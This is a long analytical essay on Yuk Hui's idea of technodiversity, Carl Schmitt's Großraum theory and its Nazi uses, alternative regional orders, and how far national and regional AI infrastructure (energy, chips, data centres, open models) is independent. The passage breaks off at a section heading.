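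In the later chapters of *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui links technodiversity to biodiversity and to what he calls noodiversity, the variety of knowledge, customs and values that people have developed in different places. He argues that people keep up local knowledge through the tools they use every day, and that they need this knowledge to live well with local plants and animals. A pesticide attacks insects by the same chemistry everywhere, but it may help in one valley and do great damage in the next. If every farmer adopts the same tools, local knowledge is lost first, and then some of the species die out.

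Hui also connects technodiversity with democracy. People who use large digital platforms have to adapt whenever a company changes the interface or the algorithm. Volunteers contributed code to Google's Android system because it was open source, but Google still decided which phones could get the new version. Hui wants communities to be able to adopt technologies for their own purposes, which requires infrastructure that a few companies don't control.

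Hui explicitly rejects a return to tradition. He separates his project from traditionalists such as the Russian ideologue Aleksandr Dugin, and wants people to take over modern technology and redirect it, not refuse it. During the Second World War, philosophers of Japan's Kyoto School treated modern science as a sign of Western decadence, which they believed Japan could overcome by returning to the core of Eastern thought. Hui uses wartime Japan as an example of the hubris that leads to war, and warns that talk of local culture can easily turn into nationalism.

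The final chapter proposes "epistemological diplomacy", or diplomacy about ways of knowing. *For a Planetary Thinking*, published by e-flux, presents Hui's view that ordinary diplomats help their countries conquer markets through culture and "soft power". Epistemological diplomats would instead help one another's societies develop different kinds of knowledge and technology. Suppose one country uses AI to maximize harvests and another uses it to manage mixed crops that keep the soil healthy. Their diplomats might arrange for farmers to test each other's methods, rather than negotiate over who could sell software to whom.

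Hui imagines the result as a world of fragments. Tan, in *Yuk Hui, ‘Machine and Sovereignty’*, quotes a passage in which the fragments join "through resonances but not through borders or doors". de Boer (2025), in *Technology and the Task of Planetary Thought*, explains that Hui wants unity without uniformity, and that a fragment needs some sovereignty to step outside the global technological system. Hui therefore can't simply dismiss the state, although he wants politics to move beyond it and thinks Carl Schmitt's regional blocs would only be larger states.

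### What would anyone build?

The most obvious complaint about Hui is that he is vague. Gardels asked him what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, since its main products so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and a surveillance state. Hui replied that a better social-credit algorithm or a better 5G network would belong to the same single technological culture as before. Some people had joked that he wanted "Daoist robots", and he took the joke as an invitation to think about how non-European thought could change the course of technology, but he didn't describe such a robot.

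De Boer finds the case for planetary thinking convincing, but he ends by asking how to make this philosophy concrete. He wants Hui to work out which relations to technology are reasonable and which are arbitrary.

Hui's defenders could answer that philosophers who change the direction of technology rarely design it themselves. Francis Bacon, for example, argued in the seventeenth century that knowledge should give people power over nature, but he didn't invent the steam engine. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants a product, but it doesn't meet de Boer's request. Without some way to recognise technodiversity, nobody can tell whether a new Chinese AI model is an example of it or only another entry in the AI race.

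Hui's argument depends on two broad categories, "Chinese thought" and "Western thought", that may not be real enough to support it. Crespín Perales's (2021) critical article on his idea of technodiversity lists orientalism (the habit of treating Asia as the timeless opposite of the West) as one of its themes. Hui told Gardels that every generalisation on this scale has exceptions, and that he risked oversimplifying. He also says his method isn't limited to China, since every non-European culture would have to reconstruct its own tradition.

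Hui says that the unity of dao and qi constrained technology in China, while Westerners made tools to overcome nature. But the historian Mark Elvin showed in *The Retreat of the Elephants* (2004) that Chinese farmers and officials cleared most of the country's forests over some three thousand years, and remade its rivers with enormous dykes and canals. People in China may have held these ideals without living up to them, but in that case the ideals constrained Chinese technology much less than Hui suggests, and they might constrain AI just as little.

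A third objection is that mathematics and engineering are the same for everyone. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, one of Hui's main influences, thought technology had a rationality that went beyond cultural differences. Hui agrees that technology has a universal dimension but insists that it has others.

The history of mathematics suggests that societies can develop different ways of doing mathematics and still reach the same results. The *Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a Chinese work about two thousand years old, solves sets of linear equations by arranging the numbers in columns and eliminating one unknown at a time. Europeans later named essentially the same method after Carl Friedrich Gauss. The *Nine Chapters* gives worked procedures for practical problems, whereas Euclid gave proofs from axioms, but the equations have the same solutions under either approach.

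Medicine offers a similar case. In the early 1970s the Chinese chemist Tu Youyou was looking for a malaria drug in sweet wormwood. A fourth-century Chinese handbook recommended soaking the plant in cold water, which made her suspect that heat was destroying the active ingredient. She extracted it at a low temperature and found artemisinin, which is now used to treat malaria around the world. Chinese medical tradition gave her a starting point that other chemists lacked, but modern chemistry and clinical trials were needed to show that the drug worked.

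These cases support a modest version of Hui's thesis, in which different traditions lead people to ask different questions and so find different things, but not the stronger idea that each tradition could have its own science. Good answers also spread between traditions once somebody finds them.

Hui's most difficult problem may come from his own account of history. If countries that refused Western technology were doomed to lose, a society that builds slower or gentler AI today could be in the same position. Vinge made this point about the singularity when he argued that a ban only lets someone else reach it first. Technodiversity would survive only if the faster societies agreed not to use their advantage, or if the slower ones had some other protection. Epistemological diplomacy is supposed to create this restraint, but Hui doesn't explain what a powerful state would gain from it.

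### One kind of AI or several?

AI is a good test of whether culture shapes technology deeply, because many countries now build it. If culture does have that effect, Chinese and American models should differ in more than language.

Early AI research gave some sign that different societies could develop different kinds of technology. *Machine and Sovereignty* cites the historian Slava Gerovitch's *Artificial Intelligence with a National Face*, which compares American and Soviet ideas of thinking in that period. Leading American researchers treated a problem as a maze, and thinking as a search for the right path through it. Some Soviet critics objected that creative people first form a new picture of the situation, rather than choosing among given paths. This is close to what Hui has in mind, since the two groups disagreed about what intelligence was before they wrote any programs. But both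 worked with digital computers, and today's language models descend from neither approach.

Nearly all the leading language models, wherever companies build them, are variants of the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Companies also train their models on much of the same text. To improve its models' mathematics, China's DeepSeek gathered 120 billion tokens (pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public web archive kept by an American nonprofit. English is by far the most common language in that archive.

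Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suggested that the resemblance goes further. They compared which items each model represented internally as similar. If an image model and a language model represent the world in the same way, the pictures closest to a given picture in the image model should match the captions closest to its caption in the language model. This overlap grew as the language models got better. Huh and colleagues proposed that good models converge because they are all learning about the same world.

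In Leroi-Gourhan's terms, this convergence would be a technical tendency, like the round wheel. The evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. The best overlap between image and language models was only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't say whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Some of the convergence could also come from the models' similar designs and data rather than from the reality they represent.

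Models also write alike. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Almost all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. On a wider set of open-ended questions, answers from DeepSeek's V3 model had an average similarity of 0.81 to those from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 to those from Qwen, another Chinese model. By this measure, sharing a country made hardly any difference. The questions were in English, however, so the test may have missed differences that would appear in Chinese.

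The language of a question seems to affect the cultural tendencies in a model's answer. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT the same psychological tests in English and Chinese. In Chinese, its answers put more weight on relationships with other people and explained behaviour more by its context. They found the same pattern in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. This is good evidence that models absorb cultural habits from text, but poor evidence of separate technologies, because one American model could show both sets of habits depending on the language used.

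Who makes a model also affects its answers, at least on politics. Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had models describe thousands of political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. Western and Chinese models differed in their ratings even when they answered in the same language. But a company can produce such differences by choosing which answers to reward late in training, without changing anything else about the model.

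Studies of the values that language models express also need careful reading. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five OpenAI models with surveys from 107 countries and territories, and found that the models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country brought them closer to that country's values in 71 to 81 per cent of cases. But in *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed that results of this kind can change with the format of the question, and that models respond erratically to instructions about culture.

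### Scarcity as a source of variety

The clearest differences in design come from a shortage of chips. American export controls kept DeepSeek from buying the best Nvidia processors, so it trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, a version made for the Chinese market that exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes how the company's engineers worked around these limits. The model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The engineers also limited how many machines had to exchange data about each token, and set aside part of every chip to manage that traffic.

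This is a technical fact in Leroi-Gourhan's sense, produced by local conditions. But the condition was American trade policy, and a company in Texas with the same chips would have had similar reasons to make the same choices. DeepSeek also started from a method that Google researchers had developed years earlier, and its design spread beyond China. According to Sebastian Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the French company Mistral used almost the same architecture for its Mistral Large 3 model in December 2025. Good engineering ideas spread quickly, which keeps making designs more alike.

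Hui wouldn't claim DeepSeek as a success, because China would still be competing on the shared time line even if it won. He mentions a similar case in a note about Huawei, which released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023. Many Chinese people celebrated the phone as a victory over American sanctions, while the United States seemed likely to respond with tighter ones.

### The Māori speech recogniser

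Projects run by language communities come closer to what Hui wants. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built a program to transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language. Karen Hao's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022), in MIT Technology Review, reports that the broadcaster asked Māori groups for help and within ten days had 310 hours of recorded speech from about 2,500 people. The program transcribed speech with 86 per cent accuracy. Te Hiku's licence for the recordings, based on the Māori principle of guardianship, allows others to use them only for the benefit of Māori people.

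The software was DeepSpeech, an open-source system from the American organisation Mozilla. So the cosmology, if that's the right word, changed why people built the program, who owned the data and what anyone could do with it, but not how the program turned sound into text. This example of Hui's "adoption" shows that a community can have a good deal of control without inventing a new kind of machine.

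A community's control over its own technology is also fragile. Tan, a lecturer in Singapore, objects that Hui puts too much hope in what he calls recursive systems, which take in unexpected events and change in response. Such a system can also absorb whatever is different and use it to become more complete. Something like this happened to the Māori language after OpenAI released a speech system called Whisper in 2022. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona and colleagues (2023) complained that the company had trained Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web. A global product could then offer the language without the community's consent, and the variety in its output would hide one company's control.

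Mahelona and colleagues speak of colonisation, and many people who worry about this kind of power care more about who gains and who loses than about cosmology. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) argue in *Decolonial AI* that AI can continue colonial relationships after colonial rule has ended. They point to people in poorer countries who label data for low wages, and to companies that test risky systems where legal protections are weak. One of their examples is the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tested its methods in elections in Nigeria and Kenya.

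Under the decolonial proposal, AI researchers would examine the assumptions and power relations in their own work, learn from the people they usually claim to be teaching, and help affected communities organise and take part in decisions. All of this could happen with ordinary transformers. Hui might reply that it would leave the direction of technology unchanged, and he has criticised postcolonial thinkers for failing to deal with technology itself. But the decolonial proposal is easier to act on, because people can check whether a company pays its data workers fairly or asks permission before it takes recordings. A company could fail both tests even if its technology drew on Daoist thought.

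## What is a regional political order, and why is it proposed as an alternative?

In a regional political order, a group of neighbouring countries settles its affairs under its own rules and tries to keep outside powers from interfering. Such an order might give a society that wants to develop technology in its own way the protection it needs from societies that develop theirs faster. If the world had several of these orders, no single government or company could decide how everyone uses AI.

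The best-known theory of a regional political order comes from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist from whom Peter Thiel borrowed the idea of the katechon. Schmitt called such an order a Großraum, or "large space". He was a Nazi, and he presented the theory while Germany was taking over its neighbours.

### From power stations to empires

In *Völkerrechtliche Großraumordnung mit Interventionsverbot für raumfremde Mächte* (roughly, "the large-space order of international law, with a ban on intervention by outside powers"), Schmitt (1941) traces the word *Großraum* to engineering, and specifically to the large power stations that German companies began building around 1900. By 1913 these had overtaken the small plants that towns and villages ran. After the First World War, engineers joined electricity grids together and piped gas over long distances from coking plants in the coalfields. People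 called the result a *Großraumwirtschaft*, a large-space economy. A town on a joined grid kept its mayor and boundaries but no longer made its own power, and Schmitt thought politics was also outgrowing the units people were used to.

His Großraum has four parts:

- a region larger than any one state
- a leading power, which he called a *Reich*, or empire
- a political idea that spreads from the leading power through the region
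- a ban on intervention by powers from outside

Schmitt's model was the Monroe Doctrine. In 1823 President James Monroe warned European governments not to found new colonies in the Americas or extend their political system there. The region was the western hemisphere, the leading power was the United States, and the political idea was republican government, as opposed to Europe's monarchies. He didn't count the British Empire as a Großraum, because it was a network of sea routes between scattered possessions.

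Elden explains in *Reading Schmitt geopolitically* that the leading power dominates the region but doesn't have to annex it. In *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), Schmitt described how a weaker state could keep its borders while a stronger one acquired military bases, control of its economy and a treaty right to intervene when order or property was in danger. Whoever ruled a territory in the sixteenth century chose its religion, but Schmitt thought that by his own time whoever controlled a territory's economy ruled it. A country could similarly keep its parliament and flag but depend on a neighbour's AI models to run its hospitals and collect its taxes.

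The ban on intervention applies to outsiders but not to the leader. In 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt announced that the Monroe Doctrine might require the United States to act as a police power in the Americas, and American troops later occupied Haiti for nineteen years.

According to Techet, in *Carl Schmitts „Grossraumlehre” im Kontext des Nationalsozialismus*, Schmitt's theory was directed against both a single law for the whole world and the traditional order of separate sovereign states. Luxembourg and Germany are equal, at least in law, under that traditional order, but not in a Großraum.

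### Three futures

In 1955 Schmitt wrote an essay on what might come after the Cold War. In *An Introduction to Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui (2025) summarises the essay's three possibilities as an unchanged order of nation-states, a union of East and West, and a world of several Großräume.

The passages of the essay that Gardels quotes in *The New Nomos Of The Planet* make the first two possibilities sound less peaceful. In the first, the world would unite because one side had won. In the second, the old balance would survive only if America dominated the air as well as the sea and managed the balance for everyone else. Gardels thinks this is roughly what happened after the Cold War. He believes this order is now breaking up into blocs, each with its own land, sea, air and digital platforms.

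These possibilities match what people expect from AI quite closely. If one country won a decisive strategic advantage, the result would be a singleton, which is a form of unity through victory. Amodei's plan for a leading coalition of democracies is more like the managed balance. Regional AI orders would be a version of the third possibility, which Schmitt favoured.

However, he required that the large spaces differ meaningfully from one another and that each be homogeneous inside. Gardels wonders how the West could meet this condition, since diversity is its basic character. The condition should also worry anyone who wants regional orders for the sake of variety. Six uniform regions would have more variety than a world with one system, but perhaps much less than today's world of nearly 200 countries. Minorities in each region would also face pressure to conform.

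### What people have used it for

Schmitt hadn't supported the Nazis before Hitler came to power in 1933, but he quickly became the regime's most prominent jurist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* records that he defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to remove Jewish influence from German law. In 1936 he was forced out of his position of power by academic rivals, who saw him as a turncoat who had converted to further his career. He then turned to international law, and his immediate motive seems to have been to justify Nazi expansion. After the war the Allies questioned him as a possible defendant at Nuremberg, and he never repented.

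Schmitt gave his lecture on the Großraum in Kiel on 1 April 1939, two weeks after Germany had invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Later that month President Franklin Roosevelt demanded that Hitler give up his territorial ambitions, and Hitler replied with a Monroe Doctrine of his own, under which Europe was none of America's business. Elden reports that Schmitt was apparently warned not to claim he had thought of it first. *Nationalsozialistische Grossraumordnung* (Gruchmann, 1962) is about the construction of this "German Monroe Doctrine". Schmitt's lecture described a region that Germany would lead, and within a few months German forces were expelling and murdering people there on a huge scale. *The Nomos of the Earth*, which Schmitt published five years after the war, doesn't mention the Nazi occupation of Europe or the Holocaust.

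According to *Machine and Sovereignty*, Kyoto School philosophers in Japan used Schmitt's concept as a theoretical basis for the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere. The Japanese government promised to free Asia from Western rule, but its army then occupied much of the region and forced hundreds of thousands of Asian labourers to build a railway between Thailand and Burma.

Aleksandr Dugin made the Großraum, or "large space", part of his plan for a Eurasian bloc led by Russia, and Hui says that people have since used this plan to justify the invasion of Ukraine. Dugin also belongs to a group of Russian thinkers who identify Western technology with the Antichrist, whereas Thiel expects the Antichrist to hold technology back. Ukraine's government asked other countries for help against Russia, but if Ukraine belongs to Russia's large space, the ban on outside intervention applies to Western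 weapons and not to Russia's invasion.

Schmitt was a Nazi, but his theory of the Großraum would be flawed whoever had written it, because it gives small states no rights against the leading power in their region. People in Germany, Japan and Russia used the theory to defend attacks on neighbouring countries, and nothing in it ruled those attacks out. Anyone who wants to revive it has to add rights for small states, which gives the leading power less reason to want it.

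Elden thinks reviving Schmitt is a serious mistake. He argues that Schmitt is dangerous because he seems useful, and that Schmitt's account of territory is thin anyway. Schmitt wrote as if the world had to choose between several large spaces and domination by one power, and Elden doubts that separate American, European, Chinese and Russian spheres would be an improvement. Hui also rejects Schmitt's politics, but he thinks condemning them is not enough. He wants to study the theory closely, as the work of an opponent, to find where it fails.

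### Why it still attracts people

The Großraum appeals to critics of a single technological future because they share Schmitt's dislike of universalism. Hui describes the Großraum as resistance to American universalism, by which he means promoting one set of values and knowledge as the only truth. Schmitt distrusted any institution that claimed to speak for humanity. In *The Concept of the Political*, he adapted a remark by the French anarchist Proudhon that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. A state that fights in humanity's name can treat its enemies as enemies of the human race while keeping the gains of war for itself.

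OpenAI, for example, says it wants artificial general intelligence to benefit all of humanity, but it is an American company under American law, and most of humanity has no say in what it builds. The American government can also decide which countries may buy the best chips. Somebody in Jakarta or São Paulo could reasonably ask whose future this is. Hui connects the singularity with the dream of a single system, and asks whether the kind of feedback that now organises life inside states could extend beyond them, until the whole world worked as one gigantic machine in the name of Kurzweil's singularity.

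A large space also has the power to refuse, which Hui's epistemological diplomacy lacks. Unlike a village, which can only ask to be left alone if it wants different technology, a bloc with its own energy, factories and army can insist on it.

Human beings have interests in common even though, as Schmitt suspected, some people use humanity as a cover for their own. Gardels argues that climate change and pandemics would undermine every bloc, however strong, unless the blocs worked together. Schmitt's suspicion also applies to regional leaders. When Japan claimed to speak for Asia, the people of Korea and China had good reason to think it was cheating.

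### Why Hui thinks blocs are not enough

Hui agrees that a multipolar world, with Eurasia as one of its poles, is an intuitive answer to present conflicts. But in *Machine and Sovereignty* he objects that Schmitt's Großraum remains "an anti-imperialist ideology". By an ideology he means a scheme that reduces a complicated world to a few opposed labels, such as liberal and authoritarian, or imperialist and oppressed. People can use such a scheme to decide whom to resist, but not to work out how to keep their own ways of living and knowing. Schmitt wanted large spaces to differ from one another but never explained what would keep them different.

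Technology makes this omission serious. If every bloc buys the same kind of chips, trains the same kind of model and uses it to sell advertisements and watch its citizens, the blocs will be politically separate but have much the same society. In e-flux, Hui complains that Schmitt never dealt adequately with the future of technology, although Schmitt had explained the history of world order largely through ships and aircraft. Hui's answer is technodiversity, a plurality of technologies that would give the blocs a basis for differing from one another.

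He also warns that a multipolar balance is not planetary thinking, because states would still compete for resources and markets, and only their shares would change. He wants political thought to get beyond the nation-state and its military and economic rivalries, and to find ways for different peoples and species to live together on one planet. *Machine and Sovereignty* therefore treats the nation-state and the Großraum as modern political forms that people will have to surpass.

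Hui is right that adding competitors doesn't change the kind of competition. Five blocs each trying to build superintelligence first would still be in a race. But he pays too little attention to how power is distributed. If a small country can buy AI services from three rival blocs, it can bargain over the price and the use of its data, which it couldn't do with a monopoly. That bargaining power might benefit its citizens, even though it doesn't amount to planetary thinking.

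Hui also struggles to say which institutions would replace those he wants to move beyond. He accepts that the state is a stage in the history of planetary thinking, not simply its opposite. Tan finds that problems of sovereignty persist in his approach. Governments that dislike an American or Chinese future will probably keep trying to build blocs until somebody describes an alternative that could defend itself.

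### Large spaces made of networks

A Großraum has a boundary, but digital systems constantly cross borders. Benjamin Bratton, a theorist of technology, tried to describe the kind of power this creates in *The Stack* (2016). He divided worldwide computing into six layers: the earth (which supplies energy and minerals), the cloud, the city, the address, the interface and the user. These layers cover the chips, data centres and models on which AI rests, as well as the streets where people use computers and the systems that give every person and object an address.

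People live under several of these authorities at once. According to the magazine Farsight, Bratton thinks we are still subjects of nations but have also become "users", which blurs the line between state and platform power. A woman in Nairobi might have a Kenyan passport, an American email account and a Chinese phone. Platforms can also become involved in territorial disputes. In 2010 a Nicaraguan commander defended his troops' presence on territory claimed by Costa Rica by citing Google Maps, which had misplaced the border.

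Bratton later argued that this worldwide system was splitting into "hemispherical stacks", as the United States, China and other powers each tried to control as many layers as they could. These stacks resemble Schmitt's large spaces because each has a leading power that tries to keep rivals out. But two stacks can operate in the same city, where offices use an American cloud and phones connect through Chinese equipment. They also depend on each other's suppliers, and on suppliers that neither controls. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines made only by one Dutch company.

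Werber (2023), in *Zweimal Großraum*, finds that Schmitt explained the large space, or Großraum, in two conflicting ways, as land that a power takes and as a web of technical and industrial networks. An electricity grid in the 1920s could fit both descriptions because its wires stayed within a region. A company with data centres on five continents has a network but no single territory. By Schmitt's standard, it looks less like a Großraum than like the British Empire, whose scattered territories were connected by shipping lanes as the company's data centres are by cables.

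The chapter of *Machine and Sovereignty* on the order of the "digital earth" ends by discussing new Großräume together with digital sovereignty and "giving colonialism". Digital sovereignty usually means that a state or region controls the networks, data and software it depends on. The philosopher Alexandre Kojève proposed "giving colonialism" in a 1957 lecture that Schmitt had helped to arrange. Kojève observed that Henry Ford had paid his workers enough to buy cars. He thought poor customers were bad customers, so rich countries should likewise give poor countries more than they took.

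Free digital services fit Kojève's phrase rather well. In 2015 Facebook offered people in India free access to a few websites. A year later the Indian regulator banned such schemes because the company that paid for the access could also choose what people saw. A free AI model might create the same dependence on a much larger scale, especially if schools and government offices organised their work around it.

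Owning the equipment would remove some of that dependence, but Hui thinks it wouldn't be enough, because infrastructure comes with assumptions about what is worth knowing and doing. A region could build its own data centres and still copy a foreign company's idea of what they are for. In e-flux, Hui writes that power now lies in infrastructure rather than parliaments, and mentions European banknotes, which show structures where older notes had portraits of famous people.

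*Machine and Sovereignty* suggests that networks of AI systems might perfect the nation-state by taking over planning and administration from public servants, or might grow into a digital order that transcends states. Hui thinks the first possibility has made the second look almost impractical. Digital sovereignty, as governments usually understand it, would strengthen the first.

### Orders that are not blocs

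Some thinkers who dislike domination by one power also dislike a world of blocs. The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang, for example, starts from the world as a whole. He revives the ancient idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", which he traces to the Zhou dynasty some three thousand years ago. In his account, the Zhou were a small people who had to govern many larger ones and couldn't do it by force alone, so they needed an order that others would find worthwhile to join.

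Zhao thinks nations always have outsiders, and are always tempted to treat them as threats or exploit them. A tianxia would have no outsiders, because everyone would belong to it. Economists often call a change an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses, but Zhao says everybody must gain. Suppose an agreement on AI is worth 10 points to one country and nothing to another. It would pass the economists' test but not Zhao's. His test would still allow enormous inequality, since an agreement worth 100 points to one country and 1 to the other would pass.

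The political scientist William Callahan has argued that tianxia could become a new hegemony with China at the centre. Zhao presents it as an order that would belong to the whole world. But the Zhou system had a king at the top, and someone in a modern version would have to decide who had gained and by how much. Dissenters would also have nowhere to go, because the order would include everyone.

The Japanese philosopher Kojin Karatani hopes for a world republic, an idea he takes from Immanuel Kant. He thinks capital, nation and state support one another, so people can't abolish one and keep the others. As Hui explains, Karatani bases this on a history of exchange. People have exchanged gifts, states have taken and redistributed goods, and people have traded goods for money in markets. Karatani expects a fourth kind of exchange, in which the gift returns in a higher form, and he thinks it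 could replace the present system.

To get there, he suggests that a country could give up its armed forces as a gift to the United Nations, which would put moral pressure on others to follow. The equivalent for AI might be a government handing its most powerful systems to an international body. In the race game described earlier, a power that was careful while its rival raced got nothing, so the plan depends on the gift changing what the rival wants. Kant himself was cautious about a world republic, and thought a league of free states was the best that governments would accept.

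A voluntary regional union is a less demanding form of regional order. The European Union began in the 1950s, when six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that none of them could secretly prepare for war. Countries apply to join and can leave, as Britain did in 2020. Germany has the largest economy, but it can lose a vote or a court case to smaller members. The union doesn't ban outside powers, and many of its members host American troops.

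| Order | Who leads | What protects a weak member | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Großraum | One dominant power | The leader's self-restraint | All other powers, which must not intervene |
| Tianxia | A world institution (China, its critics fear) | The rule that everyone must gain | Nobody |
| World republic | A federation that states have joined by giving up their arms | Common laws | Nobody |
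| Voluntary union | The members together, though large ones have more influence | Votes, courts and the right to leave | Countries that haven't joined, which can still deal with members |

Voluntary union has the best record of these, but its members argue for years, and one government can block some decisions that all the others want. It also can't make a powerful neighbour respect its rules, and its members may have to rely on an outside power for protection, as many Europeans still do.

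Electricity, where Schmitt found his word, also provides a recent example of a country moving from one region to another. Ukraine shared a grid with Russia until February 2022, when its engineers disconnected from it for a planned test hours before the Russian invasion began. Three weeks later they joined the grid of continental Europe, although Ukraine wasn't a member of the European Union. Ukraine still needed its neighbours' electricity to keep its own supply stable, but it could change which neighbours it depended on because a second grid was within reach and the countries that ran it agreed to connect.

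## How independent are the regional AI orders now being built?

AI sovereignty is a state's or region's ability to build, run and govern AI without depending on outsiders. AI depends on energy, chips, data centres, cloud services and models, all of which governments make rules for, and a region can have a lot of sovereignty at one of these layers and hardly any at another. Ukraine could leave Russia's electricity grid because it could join a second one, but a country that wants to stop relying on foreign AI needs alternatives at several layers.

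*Sovereignty in the Digital Era* (Pierucci, 2025) traces talk of digital sovereignty to China around 2000, where it emerged as a way to resist American digital power. It distinguishes sovereignty in law, the recognised right to rule a territory, from sovereignty in fact, the ability to rule it. A government may have full legal authority over a data centre on its soil and still lose the use of it if a foreign supplier stops cooperating. So it helps to ask, for each layer, who could cut the region off and how soon that would hurt.

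### Energy and chips

Most regions depend less on outsiders for energy than for the other things AI requires, since a data centre has to draw its power from a nearby grid. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the United States used 45 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2024, China 25 per cent and Europe 15 per cent. A region with spare power, such as the Gulf, can attract data centres, while one with a crowded grid will struggle to attract them even if it has good engineers.

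No region makes the best chips alone. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the American company Nvidia designs most of the AI accelerators (chips for training and running models) in public clouds, and that factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of them. Those factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML. Each accelerator also needs very fast memory, which only the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron produce. *On Sovereign Compute*, by ornncompute, puts this memory at more than 60 per cent of the production cost of Nvidia's B200. Even the United States therefore relies on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

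The American government has still managed to use this chain against China by restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips and pressing the Netherlands to hold back ASML's most advanced machines. China used its own leverage in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths, which chip makers and many other industries need. China also designs its own accelerators. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists a Chinese system that connects up to 384 Huawei Ascend chips, which helps make up for the weakness of each chip.

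A chip embargo takes effect slowly because the chips already in a region's data centres keep working. The region falls behind over several years as its rivals buy better ones.

### Who runs the data centres

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) examined how much AI computing power is on each country's territory, which countries the companies that own the data centres come from, and which countries the chip vendors come from. They studied nine public cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70 per cent of the world market.

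These companies had 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large, connected data centres. Only 132 of them, in 33 countries, had AI accelerators. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training models, while the other nine had only chips for running them. Brazil was the only country in South America on the list, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

The European Union had 27 of the 132 regions, the United States 26 and China 22, but these counts don't account for differences in cluster size. Synergy Research Group estimates that the United States has 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity.

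Europe's lead also disappears when ownership is taken into account. If a country counts as sovereign only when its own companies run the data centres, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify in the study. If the chips must be domestic too, it is hard to see any country but the United States and China qualifying. The study leaves out smaller local cloud companies, which may matter a good deal in their home markets.

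Who owns a data centre matters because two governments can claim authority over it. A Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt is subject to German law because it is in Germany, and also to American law because Microsoft is an American company. The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad, and China has similar laws.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, found 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in total. American companies ran 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value, so their projects were larger than average. Chinese companies ran 8 per cent of the projects and 5 per cent by value. Domestic operators accounted for 11 per cent of the value.

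The American share may be higher than 48 per cent, because Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify the operator for 36 per cent of the value. American companies accounted for three quarters of the value of projects with a known operator, and their share of the total would be 84 per cent if they also ran all the others. The data come from public announcements up to the autumn of 2024, and Chinese projects are probably missing, so these figures are only a rough guide.

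Spending since then has favoured the Americans. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The European Union hopes to raise €30 billion over several years for its largest AI programme, an amount the four companies would spend in less than three weeks at their planned rate. Some of the American money pays for data centres in Europe, which increases the computing power there without giving Europeans control of it.

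### Running what you couldn't train

Companies distribute their models in two ways. A closed model stays on its developer's servers or those of a cloud partner, and customers send it requests. An open model is a file of parameters that anyone can download.

Users of closed models can lose access to them quickly. On 12 June 2026, according to an account on the legal site Mondaq, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. It called the order a misunderstanding and expected to resolve it. American customers lost access too, but they could at least complain to their own government.

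Nobody can do that to an open model that is already on a local server. Open models also let a region run AI that it could never have trained. DeepSeek's V3 took nearly two months to train on about 2,000 chips, after the company had paid for the researchers and experiments that made the final run possible. But the finished model takes up only about 671 gigabytes, at one byte per parameter. A university could run its own copy on a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. The nine countries that have chips only for running models could all run open models this way.

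The open models aren't quite as good as the best American ones. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models, most of which are open, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 led an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis with 58 points. Xiaomi said that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of the next two open models, which were also Chinese. The gap may hardly matter to a hospital summarising patients' notes, but it probably would to an army defending its networks against the best model.

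An open model makes its users independent only of its developer. They still need chips, and a national service needs far more than one server. Newer models also use more computing power for each answer because they reason for longer and work as agents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that this raised the need for computing power to at least a hundred times what people had expected a year earlier. Nvidia benefits from high estimates because it sells the chips, but he is right that the need has grown. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their models, which would leave foreign users with versions that slowly go out of date.

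### What the two leading powers offer

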